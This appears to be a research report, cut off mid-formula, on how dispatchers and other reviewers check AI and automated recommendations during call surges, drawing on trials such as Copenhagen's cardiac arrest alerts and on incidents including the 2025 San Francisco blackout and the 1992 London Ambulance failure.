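Railway dispatchers face a similar queue when trains run late on a busy line, because each delay creates conflicts over tracks and each solution can create new ones. DB InfraGO, the company that runs Germany's rail network, is testing software that recommends which train should go first or which track it should use. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes the live pilot, which covers six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day.

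The software takes a snapshot of the traffic and spends up to 60 seconds searching for the plan that causes the least total delay, usually over the next 20 minutes. It uses a plan only if it can prove that the plan is within 10% of the best possible one. Machine learning only gives the search a good starting point, partly because the company must be able to show that it treats all train operators fairly. Because the trains keep moving during the search, the software checks the plan against their latest positions before recommending it.

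The dispatcher reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains in the main control system, and decides whether it is reasonable. If it is, the dispatcher telephones the signal setter, who controls the signals and points locally. Zieger and Richta report that because of these steps, dispatchers often don't use the recommendations, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts.

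In the pilot, busy dispatchers ignore recommendations rather than approve them all, because accepting one takes more work than ignoring it. Ignoring correct advice is disuse, but the cause seems to be the telephone call more than any distrust of the software. The company plans to build the recommendations into the main control system, so that a dispatcher can accept one with a click and the signal setter can accept or reject it on their own screen. That should get more good advice carried out when dispatchers are busy. It will also make bad recommendations much easier to approve, so the signal setter's check will matter more.

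No one can yet judge either effect from the pilot. Dispatchers can give a recommendation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but Zieger and Richta, who work for the company, publish no acceptance rates and no count of wrong recommendations. Their remark about stressful situations is a rare and valuable observation from live work, but they give no numbers to support it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage electricity network. Most assistants make one recommendation for the operator to accept or reject, but GridOptions presents several options with evidence for and against each. This is meant to make operators use their own expertise to choose, rather than blindly follow the software or dismiss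 it.

The idea is plausible, but the paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment with operators. Comparing four options also takes longer than approving one. When a storm brings down several power lines within minutes, operators may just take the top option, and the tool would work much like one that gives a single recommendation.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe an assistant that warns the grid operator in advance when it has little confidence in its next action. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic, includes an alarm function in its grid assistant. Such warnings could direct a busy operator to the decisions that most need a person. But an AI is likely to be least confident in unusual conditions, so the warnings may cluster when the operator has the least time for them.

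CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, reports that the project has demonstrated its framework in all three fields, using simulated networks. It lists robustness, transparency, explainability and usability as the measures. None of these shows how many of a tool's errors an overloaded operator would catch.

### How close the studies come to a surge

Tests with users are uncommon in this field, whatever the workload. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) looked closely at 25 studies from the previous decade that dealt with situation awareness, trust or explanations. Only 11 involved users in the evaluation. Two concerned railways and one concerned air traffic control.

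The more recent studies discussed here differ in how they treated workload and wrong advice.

| Study | Who took part | Workload | Wrong or missing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 undergraduates | Rated by participants, not set by researchers | 6 of 30 conflicts |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 engineering students | Constant | 1 of 19 diagnoses |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 engineering students | Constant | Once or twice per session |
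| Amazu and colleagues | Mostly chemical engineering students | An alarm flood in one scenario of three | No planned errors |
| *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment* | Air traffic controllers | 25 to 55 aircraft an hour | Not studied |
| Zieger and Richta | Working train dispatchers | Whatever the day brought | Not reported |

None of these studies gave people wrong advice under both lower and higher workloads and counted how much of it they caught. Griffiths and colleagues came closest, because their automation failed and they had a workload measure for each failure. The researchers in the formaldehyde plant study created an overload but didn't include wrong advice.

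The reliance on students probably affects how many errors people miss more than whether they miss any, since experienced controllers also overlooked a conflict when their aid did. Experience may change which source people consult first. When Abbas and colleagues looked at six of their participants individually, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures to the AI's suggestions. Six people are too few to draw conclusions from, but if veteran dispatchers behave the same way, they might catch more errors when queues are short but lose more time during a surge.

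These studies also don't cover software that analyzes a caller's speech and suggests in fluent prose what is wrong. Griffiths and Manzey used automation with failures scripted in advance, the German railway uses mathematical optimization, and the chemical plant's assistant recommends settings for valves and cooling water. In Manzey's simulation, the readings always clearly contradicted a false diagnosis. A caller's account of a fall is seldom that clear, so a dispatcher who checks the right information may still find nothing that plainly rules out the suggestion.

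Simulator studies are also short. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits that take months or years to form at work had to form within a few hours in their laboratory. The students saw a wrong diagnosis after at most 18 correct ones in the first experiment and 20 in the second. A dispatcher whose software is wrong once in 200 cases could work several shifts without seeing an error, and then see the first one during a storm.

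## How do emergency dispatchers use AI alerts, and what does a queue do to their calls?

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran the first randomized trial of AI alerts on live emergency calls. The alerts didn't clearly change how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognized, although the software was better at detecting them than the dispatchers were. The trial is useful evidence about disuse, but it didn't examine what happens when other calls are waiting. Most of what researchers know about queues comes from studies of dispatchers who work without AI.

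### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used software to monitor calls for 16 months from September 2018. Every second, it estimated the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate crossed a threshold, a computer randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or follow it, which meant immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, couldn't tell when the computer had withheld an alert.

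The software processed 169,049 calls. It missed about a quarter of the service's calls because the servers were too small and sometimes went down. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of those entered the trial. Most of these were false alarms. After excluding false alarms, repeat calls, and calls where someone had already started CPR, the researchers had 654 confirmed arrests to compare.

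| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognized by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true effect on recognition could be anywhere from about two percentage points worse to seven points better. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point gain, but dispatchers recognized so many of the flagged arrests without help that a gain that large was impossible.

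Of all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, the software detected 85.0% and dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the group with alerts, the software raised the alarm about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized the arrest. But only 17.8% of its alarms were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts. They thought they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the software needed to raise fewer false alarms. They also suggested that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognizing cardiac arrests without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

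### Ignoring a correct alert

Dispatchers failed to recognize 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert, which are cases of disuse. Timing suggests that the alerts had little influence on the other cases either. Dispatchers recognized the arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

Dispatchers had a reason to be skeptical, because 82% of the alerts in that group were false. Parasuraman and Riley would expect disuse when false alerts are this common.

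Following every alert would still have added little to ambulance demand on an ordinary day. The researchers estimated that dispatchers in the two groups combined would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses, increasing the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognized. A service with spare ambulances might accept that, but during a storm the extra responses could delay help for other patients.

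The trial provides much less evidence about automation bias. The computer showed dispatchers 2,122 false alerts and hid another 2,161. Comparing the responses to the two sets would have shown how often false alerts misled dispatchers, but the published results combine them. The trial also left out the 15% of arrests that the software missed, about 170 cases, because only flagged calls could enter it. It therefore can't show whether dispatchers who get used to alerts become less likely to notice an arrest when no alert appears.

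### Trials and deployments since then

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two of which were randomized trials. In eleven, researchers built a model and tested it on past data, but not on independent data from elsewhere. The review excluded conference papers, so it may have missed some recent work. AI for recognizing strokes seems to be at an earlier stage, judging by *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a Norwegian model retrospectively.

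In two of the studies in the review, cardiac arrest software already in use detected about 85% of arrests. In one, it recognised them in a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The arrests it missed often involved language barriers, misleading descriptions or callers who reported normal breathing. People also find such calls hard. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) found that callers and dispatchers often mistake the gasping that can accompany cardiac arrest for normal breathing. The absence of an alert is therefore least reassuring on the calls where dispatchers most need help.

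In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report the second randomized trial, which ran at two Swedish dispatch centers between 2021 and 2024 and covered times when ambulances had run short. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of these situations, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose who should get the ambulance.

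The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct in 55.7%. The gain is uncertain because it barely reached statistical significance and Lee and colleagues rated the trial as having a high risk of bias.

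Dispatchers followed the software's advice in 80.9% of situations. Without seeing it, they made the same choice as the software 54.0% of the time. Always following the advice would have been right in 72.2% of situations. These figures imply that dispatchers overrode the software in about 126 of 660 situations, and that overrides that worsened the choice outnumbered those that improved it by roughly 26.

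The software also showed a confidence level, but dispatchers hardly used it. They followed 81.7% of the high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the others, although the high-confidence ones were right much more often (78.5% compared with 67.4%).

The Swedish dispatchers probably accepted more advice than those in Copenhagen because they had asked for it, and because an ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. Some may have asked again after receiving no advice. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons, mostly because dispatchers repeated them with the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the computer had first assigned the dispatcher to get no advice.

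This trial comes closer to a surge than Copenhagen's, but it involved a shortage of ambulances, and the researchers did not measure how many unanswered calls were waiting. Dispatchers also had to stop and press the button, so the trial may underrepresent their busiest moments.

### What dispatchers skip when calls are waiting

For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024), Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues interviewed 15 dispatchers at Oslo's emergency medical center, which handles more than 260,000 calls a year. All of them described an exceptionally high workload and too few staff. Calls often queued, the center missed its targets for answering them, and dispatchers felt they had to keep calls short.

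The dispatchers shortened calls by asking about symptoms but not about medical history or medication. They also seldom had time to consult a colleague or the doctor on duty. The skipped questions and consultations matter most in unclear cases. The dispatchers said that a suddenly weak arm or a drooping face is easy to recognize as a possible stroke, but that confusion or dizziness is hard to tell apart from less urgent problems. If the man who fell in his kitchen had been confused but able to move both arms, the dispatcher would have needed to ask about his medical history and medication, which dispatchers tend to skip when other calls are waiting.

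An earlier study of the same center found that dispatchers spent a median of only 55 seconds assessing patients whose strokes they missed. Haste may explain some of those misses, but a call that sounds harmless will be short even on a quiet night. The interviews are also limited, since they cover only what 15 volunteers at one center remembered and believed. However, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite an older Swedish study of cardiac arrest calls in which dispatchers who seemed stressed left out essential questions.

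The workload in Oslo also made it harder for dispatchers to learn from mistakes. They rarely found out what had been wrong with a patient, and the center had stopped reviewing each dispatcher's calls annually because it was too busy and had new staff to train. A dispatcher who never hears about missed strokes can't tell whether shorter calls are causing them.

### Call volume and the quality of triage

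Few studies quantify these accounts. The closest is *Factors affecting medical file documentation during telephone triage* (Heidet, Canoui-Poitrine and colleagues, 2019), which examined 748 calls that led a center near Paris to send a doctor to the patient's home. An assistant there answers the phone, and a doctor then questions the caller. In 60% of the files, the doctor had not recorded that any danger sign, such as chest pain, was absent.

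The odds of this omission were 1.8 times as high when assistants spent more than 26.1% of their shift on the phone. If half of the files lacked such a note at quieter times, about 64% would lack one at busier times. The doctors' time on the phone made no clear difference, which is surprising because they decided what to do and completed the medical record. Heidet and colleagues suggest assistants may pass on information aloud that nobody writes down.

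The study measured what doctors recorded, and a doctor can ask about chest pain without recording the answer. Spending a little over a quarter of a shift on the phone is also far from a surge.

Larger studies have not answered the question. *Variation in accessibility of the population to an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* covers more than 2.5 million calls to six French centers and relates how busy the staff were to how many calls they answered within 20 seconds. It measures delay but not whether the decisions were right. Bensoussan, Vannier and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting communication time in an emergency medical communication centers*, analyzed 108,548 files but had no data on workload and couldn't tell whether a lack of available ambulances had led staff to change a decision.

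### Why sending too much is the safer mistake

Overtriage means giving a case a higher priority than it needs, and undertriage means giving it a lower one. In *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015) compared dispatchers' priorities with ambulance crews' assessments of patients in the Swiss canton of Vaud. They found that 78% of ambulances sent with lights and sirens went to patients who turned out not to need that response, while 4.6% of those sent without lights and sirens went to patients who did. A later Swiss study found rates of 71% and 3%.

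*The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018), a review that includes both studies, describes dispatch systems as deliberately overtriaging to avoid missing critical patients. It also found that most of the evidence on accuracy was weak, with no consensus on acceptable rates of overtriage or undertriage.

A supervisor told one dispatcher in Oslo that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance." Managers there rarely raised overtriage as a problem, but complaints about missed emergencies were a real worry. The dispatchers closely followed the written protocol, which one called a "lifeline", even when they thought a patient didn't need an ambulance, because it protected them if someone complained.

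A simple calculation shows how strongly these incentives can affect decisions. It makes sense to send an urgent response when the chance of a real emergency is above

p* = cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as sending a needless response, p* is 1/21, or about 5%. A dispatcher who fears blame may act as if the ratio were higher.

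Dispatchers are probably more likely to correct undertriage they notice than overtriage, because raising a call's priority is safer for them than lowering it. Suppose the software recommends lights and sirens for what sounds like a sprained ankle. A dispatcher who lowers the priority gains nothing if that is right and may face a complaint if it is wrong, so the suggestion will probably stand. If the software recommends low priority for chest pain, the dispatcher can safely raise it, even if the call turns out to be minor.

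But dispatchers have to notice the problem first, and when calls are waiting they may not ask the question that would reveal it. Accepting a low priority may also feel safer if the center treats the AI's suggestion as part of the protocol, because a dispatcher who accepted "fall, low priority" could then say they had followed the rules.

The ignored alerts in Copenhagen don't necessarily contradict this reasoning, even though following them would have been the cautious choice. The trial measured whether dispatchers recognized a cardiac arrest, and a dispatcher can send urgent help without recognizing one. Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the false-alert calls got a full cardiac arrest response anyway.

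A second human reviewer can also shift the balance between undertriage and overtriage without improving accuracy. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) covered 25,025 Swedish calls. Undertriage was more common when dispatchers asked a nurse for support (32.0% of calls, compared with 22.9% when they did not), while overtriage was 26.4% in both groups.

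When a nurse was involved, staff gave top priority to 29.6% of the patients who needed it and 15.2% of those who didn't. Dispatchers working alone gave it to 54.6% and 32.7%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5 with a nurse and 0.6 without, so the two groups distinguished urgent patients about equally well. The criterion (c) was 0.8 with a nurse and 0.2 without, so staff were much more reluctant to give top priority when a nurse was involved. Dispatchers probably asked for help with unusual calls, so the nurses may not have caused the difference.

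### When no ambulances are left

A needless response does more harm when it takes the last ambulance. *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, an interview study from Sweden, describes how dispatchers weigh the number and location of available ambulances and the need to keep some in reserve for sudden emergencies. If scarcity makes a needless response five times as harmful, p* in the example rises from about 5% to 20%. A patient with a 10% chance of being in danger would then get an urgent response on a quiet night but have to wait during the storm.

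Overtriage also makes the queue harder to sort. If the Swiss rate of 78% applied to ten top-priority patients waiting for an ambulance, only about two would need that priority, and the dispatcher could not identify them from the label alone.

Dispatchers would then have good reason to challenge the AI's high-priority suggestions, because each one they accept may delay someone else. They would welcome a low-priority suggestion because it leaves one fewer patient competing for the next ambulance. Wrong low-priority suggestions might therefore get the least scrutiny when dispatchers have the least time to ask more questions. These errors may also affect some patients more than others. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* found that older patients and women had higher odds of wrongly getting a low priority.

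This reversal is a prediction from the incentives, and no study has tested it. The Swedish trial took place during ambulance shortages but included only patients whom nurses had already judged to be low priority. The two centers usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, but a severe storm could use up that reserve.

Researchers have also not measured the catch rate of dispatchers using AI during a real surge. Blomberg and colleagues did not record the length of the queue. Even if they had, they could not have reliably compared busy and quiet hours, because dispatchers missed only 22 cardiac arrests that the AI had flagged over 16 months.

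## What happened in real surges, and did the automation fail at the same time?

In several real surges, automation became less reliable or slower just when staff had the least time to check it. The best-documented cases mostly involved delays and staff who couldn't correct the software. None includes a count of the wrong recommendations that reviewers approved.

The same event can cause both a surge in calls and errors in the automation. Software tends to do best on cases like those its designers planned for or trained it on. A storm brings unfamiliar cases, such as callers shouting over the wind and streets that are open on the map but under water, so the AI may make more errors. It also brings more calls, which leaves reviewers less time to check each recommendation.

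In the six-dispatcher example, reviewers with 24 seconds per check missed 3.4 errors an hour at 150 cases an hour, when the AI was wrong in 5% of cases. If the storm doubles the AI's error rate to 10%, they miss about 6.7:

150 × 0.10 × e^(−2 × 0.4) ≈ 6.7

Missed errors have risen elevenfold, from 0.6 an hour on a quiet night, because there are 1.7 times as many cases, an error is 3.3 times as likely to be missed in the shorter check, and the AI is wrong twice as often. If each missed error takes 20 minutes to repair, they create about 135 minutes of extra work an hour, more than two dispatchers can do.

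This assumes that the software's errors during the storm are as easy to find as its ordinary ones. If reviewers find them only half as fast, they miss about 10 an hour. Records from a real surge would confirm the whole account only if they showed more cases, less accurate software and reviewers missing a larger share of the software's errors.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In response to questions from the state commission that regulates driverless taxis, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

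Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits until someone answers. Remote assistants are employees who can see the car's surroundings and advise it. The times below come from Waymo's filing, except the time of the mayor's text message, which comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

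| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights fail, but for several hours the cars cross dark intersections without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
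| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park the cars or bring them back |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The regulator's definition covers stops where a car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the filing shows that at most 829 cars made those stops, so some must have stopped more than once.

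The total also overstates the effect of slow answers. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behavior. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account of the outage, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo hasn't published how many confirmation requests it received or how long the cars waited for answers. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for more than 3,000 cars. If 70 were also on duty in December, all 829 cars requested confirmation at once, and each answer took a minute, the assistants would have needed about 12 minutes to answer every request, even if no car in any other city needed help. The 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time,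 but each could send another request at the next dark intersection.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on March 2, 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of emergency management, said that staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City crews also had to move stalled cars, which Carroll said made them "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

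In its more limited written account, Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved and declined to speculate about what else the responders had experienced. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had earlier told the state commission that cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". At the city hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper accepted responsibility for the communication failures and said the company had not immediately canceled trips because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. Waymo also said that the electric utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

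The two accounts are largely compatible. Three obstructed emergency crews are few compared with 1,593 stops, but a 40-minute ambulance delay can be disastrous for a patient. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long each stalled car blocked traffic, which is the important information still missing.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. With a much larger fleet, hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Soon after the outage, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noted that some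 robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might therefore clear a car that still couldn't move.

The known harm came from delay at a required check, and neither Waymo nor the city reported that a remote assistant had approved an unsafe crossing. The blackout is strong evidence that unusual conditions can overload reviewers, but it doesn't show whether hurried reviewers make worse decisions. It's only weak evidence that the AI became less accurate, because although the cars asked for help more often, most then drove on, and nobody has shown how many would have made a mistake without confirmation.

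Approving every request quickly could have been dangerous too. Driverless car companies have said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but according to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

Later events give more reason to question the cars' accuracy in unusual conditions. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Police directed traffic by hand during the San Francisco blackout, so this error could matter more often in another outage. Also in November, several of the company's cars stalled on flooded San Francisco streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

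### London, October 26 and 27, 1992

Software errors can create a surge on an ordinary day, as they did at the London Ambulance Service. Its dispatch software proposed which ambulance to send, though it was not AI in the modern sense. The *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) reconstructs the failure in detail.

For months, dispatchers had used the software alongside paper records and could correct a vehicle's status and override a proposed ambulance. At 7 a.m. on October 26, managers took away the paper backup, rearranged the control room and separated the staff who assigned ambulances from the radio operators. From then on, staff were to use only the ambulances the software proposed, which the inquiry called "a high risk move".

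The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio messages sometimes failed, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none at all. When few calls were coming in, staff could cope with the resulting errors. As the day got busier, wrong information built up, and the software sent several ambulances to one incident or chose one farther away than necessary. It also listed fewer ambulances as free, so each search covered a larger area and took longer.

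Inconsistent information also produced exception messages, which staff had to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the growing lists slowed the software, which didn't sort them by importance. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point, staff cleared the whole list to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

People who were still waiting called again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about 10 minutes. Delays also frustrated the crews. The inquiry thought this frustration might have led some to press the status buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which would have made the software's information even worse.

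The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average October day, although managers had blamed unusually high demand. After adjusting for the extra repeat calls, the inquiry found that call numbers were only 6% above average. Most of the apparent surge came from people calling about ambulances that hadn't arrived.

A simple formula shows how quickly this kind of work can grow. If each call or message leads on average to g more, N original ones become

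N / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, 100 original calls and messages become 200. If g is 0.9, they become 1,000, and if it is 1 or more, the work never ends. The inquiry didn't estimate g, which would have changed during the day as delays lengthened, but the formula shows why a small rise in the software's error rate can matter much more when staff are already falling behind.

London comes close to confirming the whole account, because the software's choices got worse as the day got busier and staff corrected fewer of them. But managers had made corrections harder that morning, so the failure can't show how much a longer queue alone would have reduced checking. The calls were also not unusual, and the software was working from poor information about its ambulances.

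On the afternoon of October 27, staff returned to the partly manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. This suggests that being able to override the software mattered, although the service had also put more call-takers on each shift. A separate programming error crashed the system at about 2 a.m. on November 4, when few calls were coming in, so the crash is not evidence about surges.

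### Long Island, August 4, 2020

Tropical Storm Isaias left 513,790 electricity customers on Long Island without power at the peak. PSEG Long Island, which ran the network, used software that combined customers' reports with signals from equipment to predict what had failed. The software also created repair jobs for crews and estimated when each customer's power would return.

LIPA's *Tropical Storm Isaias 30-Day Report* (2020), a preliminary investigation for the public authority that owns the network, found that the software couldn't process the reports fast enough and at times became unusable. When a submission timed out, the automated phone service sent the report again, so the software had to process old reports repeatedly.

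The estimated repair times were wrong for a simpler reason. The company normally allowed two or four hours, depending on the fault, and for Isaias it multiplied these figures by 12. It therefore told customers to expect repairs within 24 or 48 hours, before anyone knew how much damage the storm had done. Full restoration took eight days. When the promised time passed, customers contacted the company again, which probably slowed the software further. Operators tried to correct the estimates later in the storm, but the software responded too slowly. Wrong information also wasted repair crews' time. Many trucks arrived at places that needed no restoration, according to *LIPA*, a New York State Senate news article about the storm systems.

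Here the automation failed during the surge, and its errors added to the work. Operators were trying to change the wrong estimates, so automation bias doesn't explain why those estimates remained. The storm was only part of the cause. LIPA later concluded that the problems were preventable and that their root cause was poor management. Staff had warned in July, before the storm, that critical systems were performing poorly.

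### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hospitals have better data on how a crisis changes a predictive model's output. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high score triggers an alert that a nurse or doctor has to assess.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

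| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Cancellations explain only part of the change. If every patient who stayed away had been too healthy to trigger an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or whose illness produced higher scores for some other reason.

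The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. Nurses no longer had to attend to the alerts, but they also lost any warning the alerts gave of real sepsis.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts had become less accurate or how often staff followed them. They also point out that even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals' procedures assume a bacterial infection. The study is therefore good evidence that a change in patients can rapidly increase alerts, but not that reviewers missed more errors.

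Other studies of medical models report mixed results on accuracy. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* retested a COVID-19 model on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. The model's performance fell only modestly, except that a smaller share of its warnings were right, probably because fewer patients died or needed ventilators. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a model that predicted hospital admission from the emergency department became worse at ranking patients who needed admission above those who didn't after the pandemic began. But it improved on a second measure, which depends on how many of its positive predictions are right.

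These results can differ because the share of correct alerts depends on how common the emergency is. Suppose a model catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 6% of the others. If 3.5% of patients have sepsis, about 27% of its alerts are correct. If sepsis becomes twice as common, that share rises to 43%, although the model has not improved. If it becomes half as common, the share drops to 15%.

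In dispatch, the share of high-priority suggestions that are correct could rise or fall depending on the type of surge. A heat wave that brings many more serious emergencies could raise it, and a storm that mainly brings calls about fallen branches could lower it. A center therefore can't assume that its AI's error rate will double, as in the six-dispatcher example, or that it will stay the same.

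Sepsis alerts are also a heavy burden outside surges. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the newer version was more accurate than the original at all four health systems they studied. Yet with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged hospital stays involved sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. Since the same threshold can perform so differently across hospitals, it may also stop suiting a single hospital when its patients suddenly change.

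*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to alert fatigue and the burden on staff. Staff may have read some alerts without acknowledging them, but the figure suggests that widespread disuse can develop even outside the first wave of a pandemic.

### A recall with no AI reviewer

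No published account seems to describe human review of AI recommendations during a product-recall surge in service scheduling or complaint handling. The closest documented case is from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, where one employee initially screened all vehicle complaints.

In 2014, General Motors began recalling 8.7 million US vehicles because of a faulty ignition switch. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 vehicle complaints that year, or about 330 each working day, up from 214 a day in 2013. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) doesn't attribute the increase to the recall, though the timing makes a connection plausible.

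The screener spent about half of each day on other work. If that left four hours for complaints, each would get about 44 seconds. The auditors found that the screener decided within seconds and passed about 10% of complaints to specialists. They confirmed that percentage for only one week and had no comparable figure from a quieter year, so the audit can't show that the extra complaints made screening worse. Staff had missed important evidence long before the surge. In 2007, two employees reviewed a police report that identified the ignition switch as a possible cause of an airbag failure, and neither recorded the connection.

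The screener generally didn't pass on complaints that seemed to fall under an existing recall. During a large recall, this would remove many duplicates quickly, but it could also hide a similar defect that the recall didn't cover. The screener estimated that owners identified the wrong part in 50% to 75% of complaints. AI that sorted complaints by the part the owner had selected would often rely on the wrong part, and a reviewer with 44 seconds would have little time to notice.

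## How much staff does careful review need during a surge?

At 150 cases an hour, the six-dispatcher desk from the earlier example would need about twelve people to spend a minute checking each AI suggestion and still answer nine calls in ten within 15 seconds. Eight people could keep the queue from growing without limit, but callers would wait almost five minutes on average.

### The Erlang C formula

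These figures come from Erlang C, a formula that call centers use to plan staffing. It starts with the offered load, a, which is the average number of dispatchers the work keeps busy. At 150 cases an hour and three minutes each, that is 150 × 3 / 60 = 7.5. With s dispatchers on duty, utilization (ρ) is a/s, and the chance that a caller has to wait is

P(wait) = W / (W + F)

W = (a^s / s!) / (1 − ρ)

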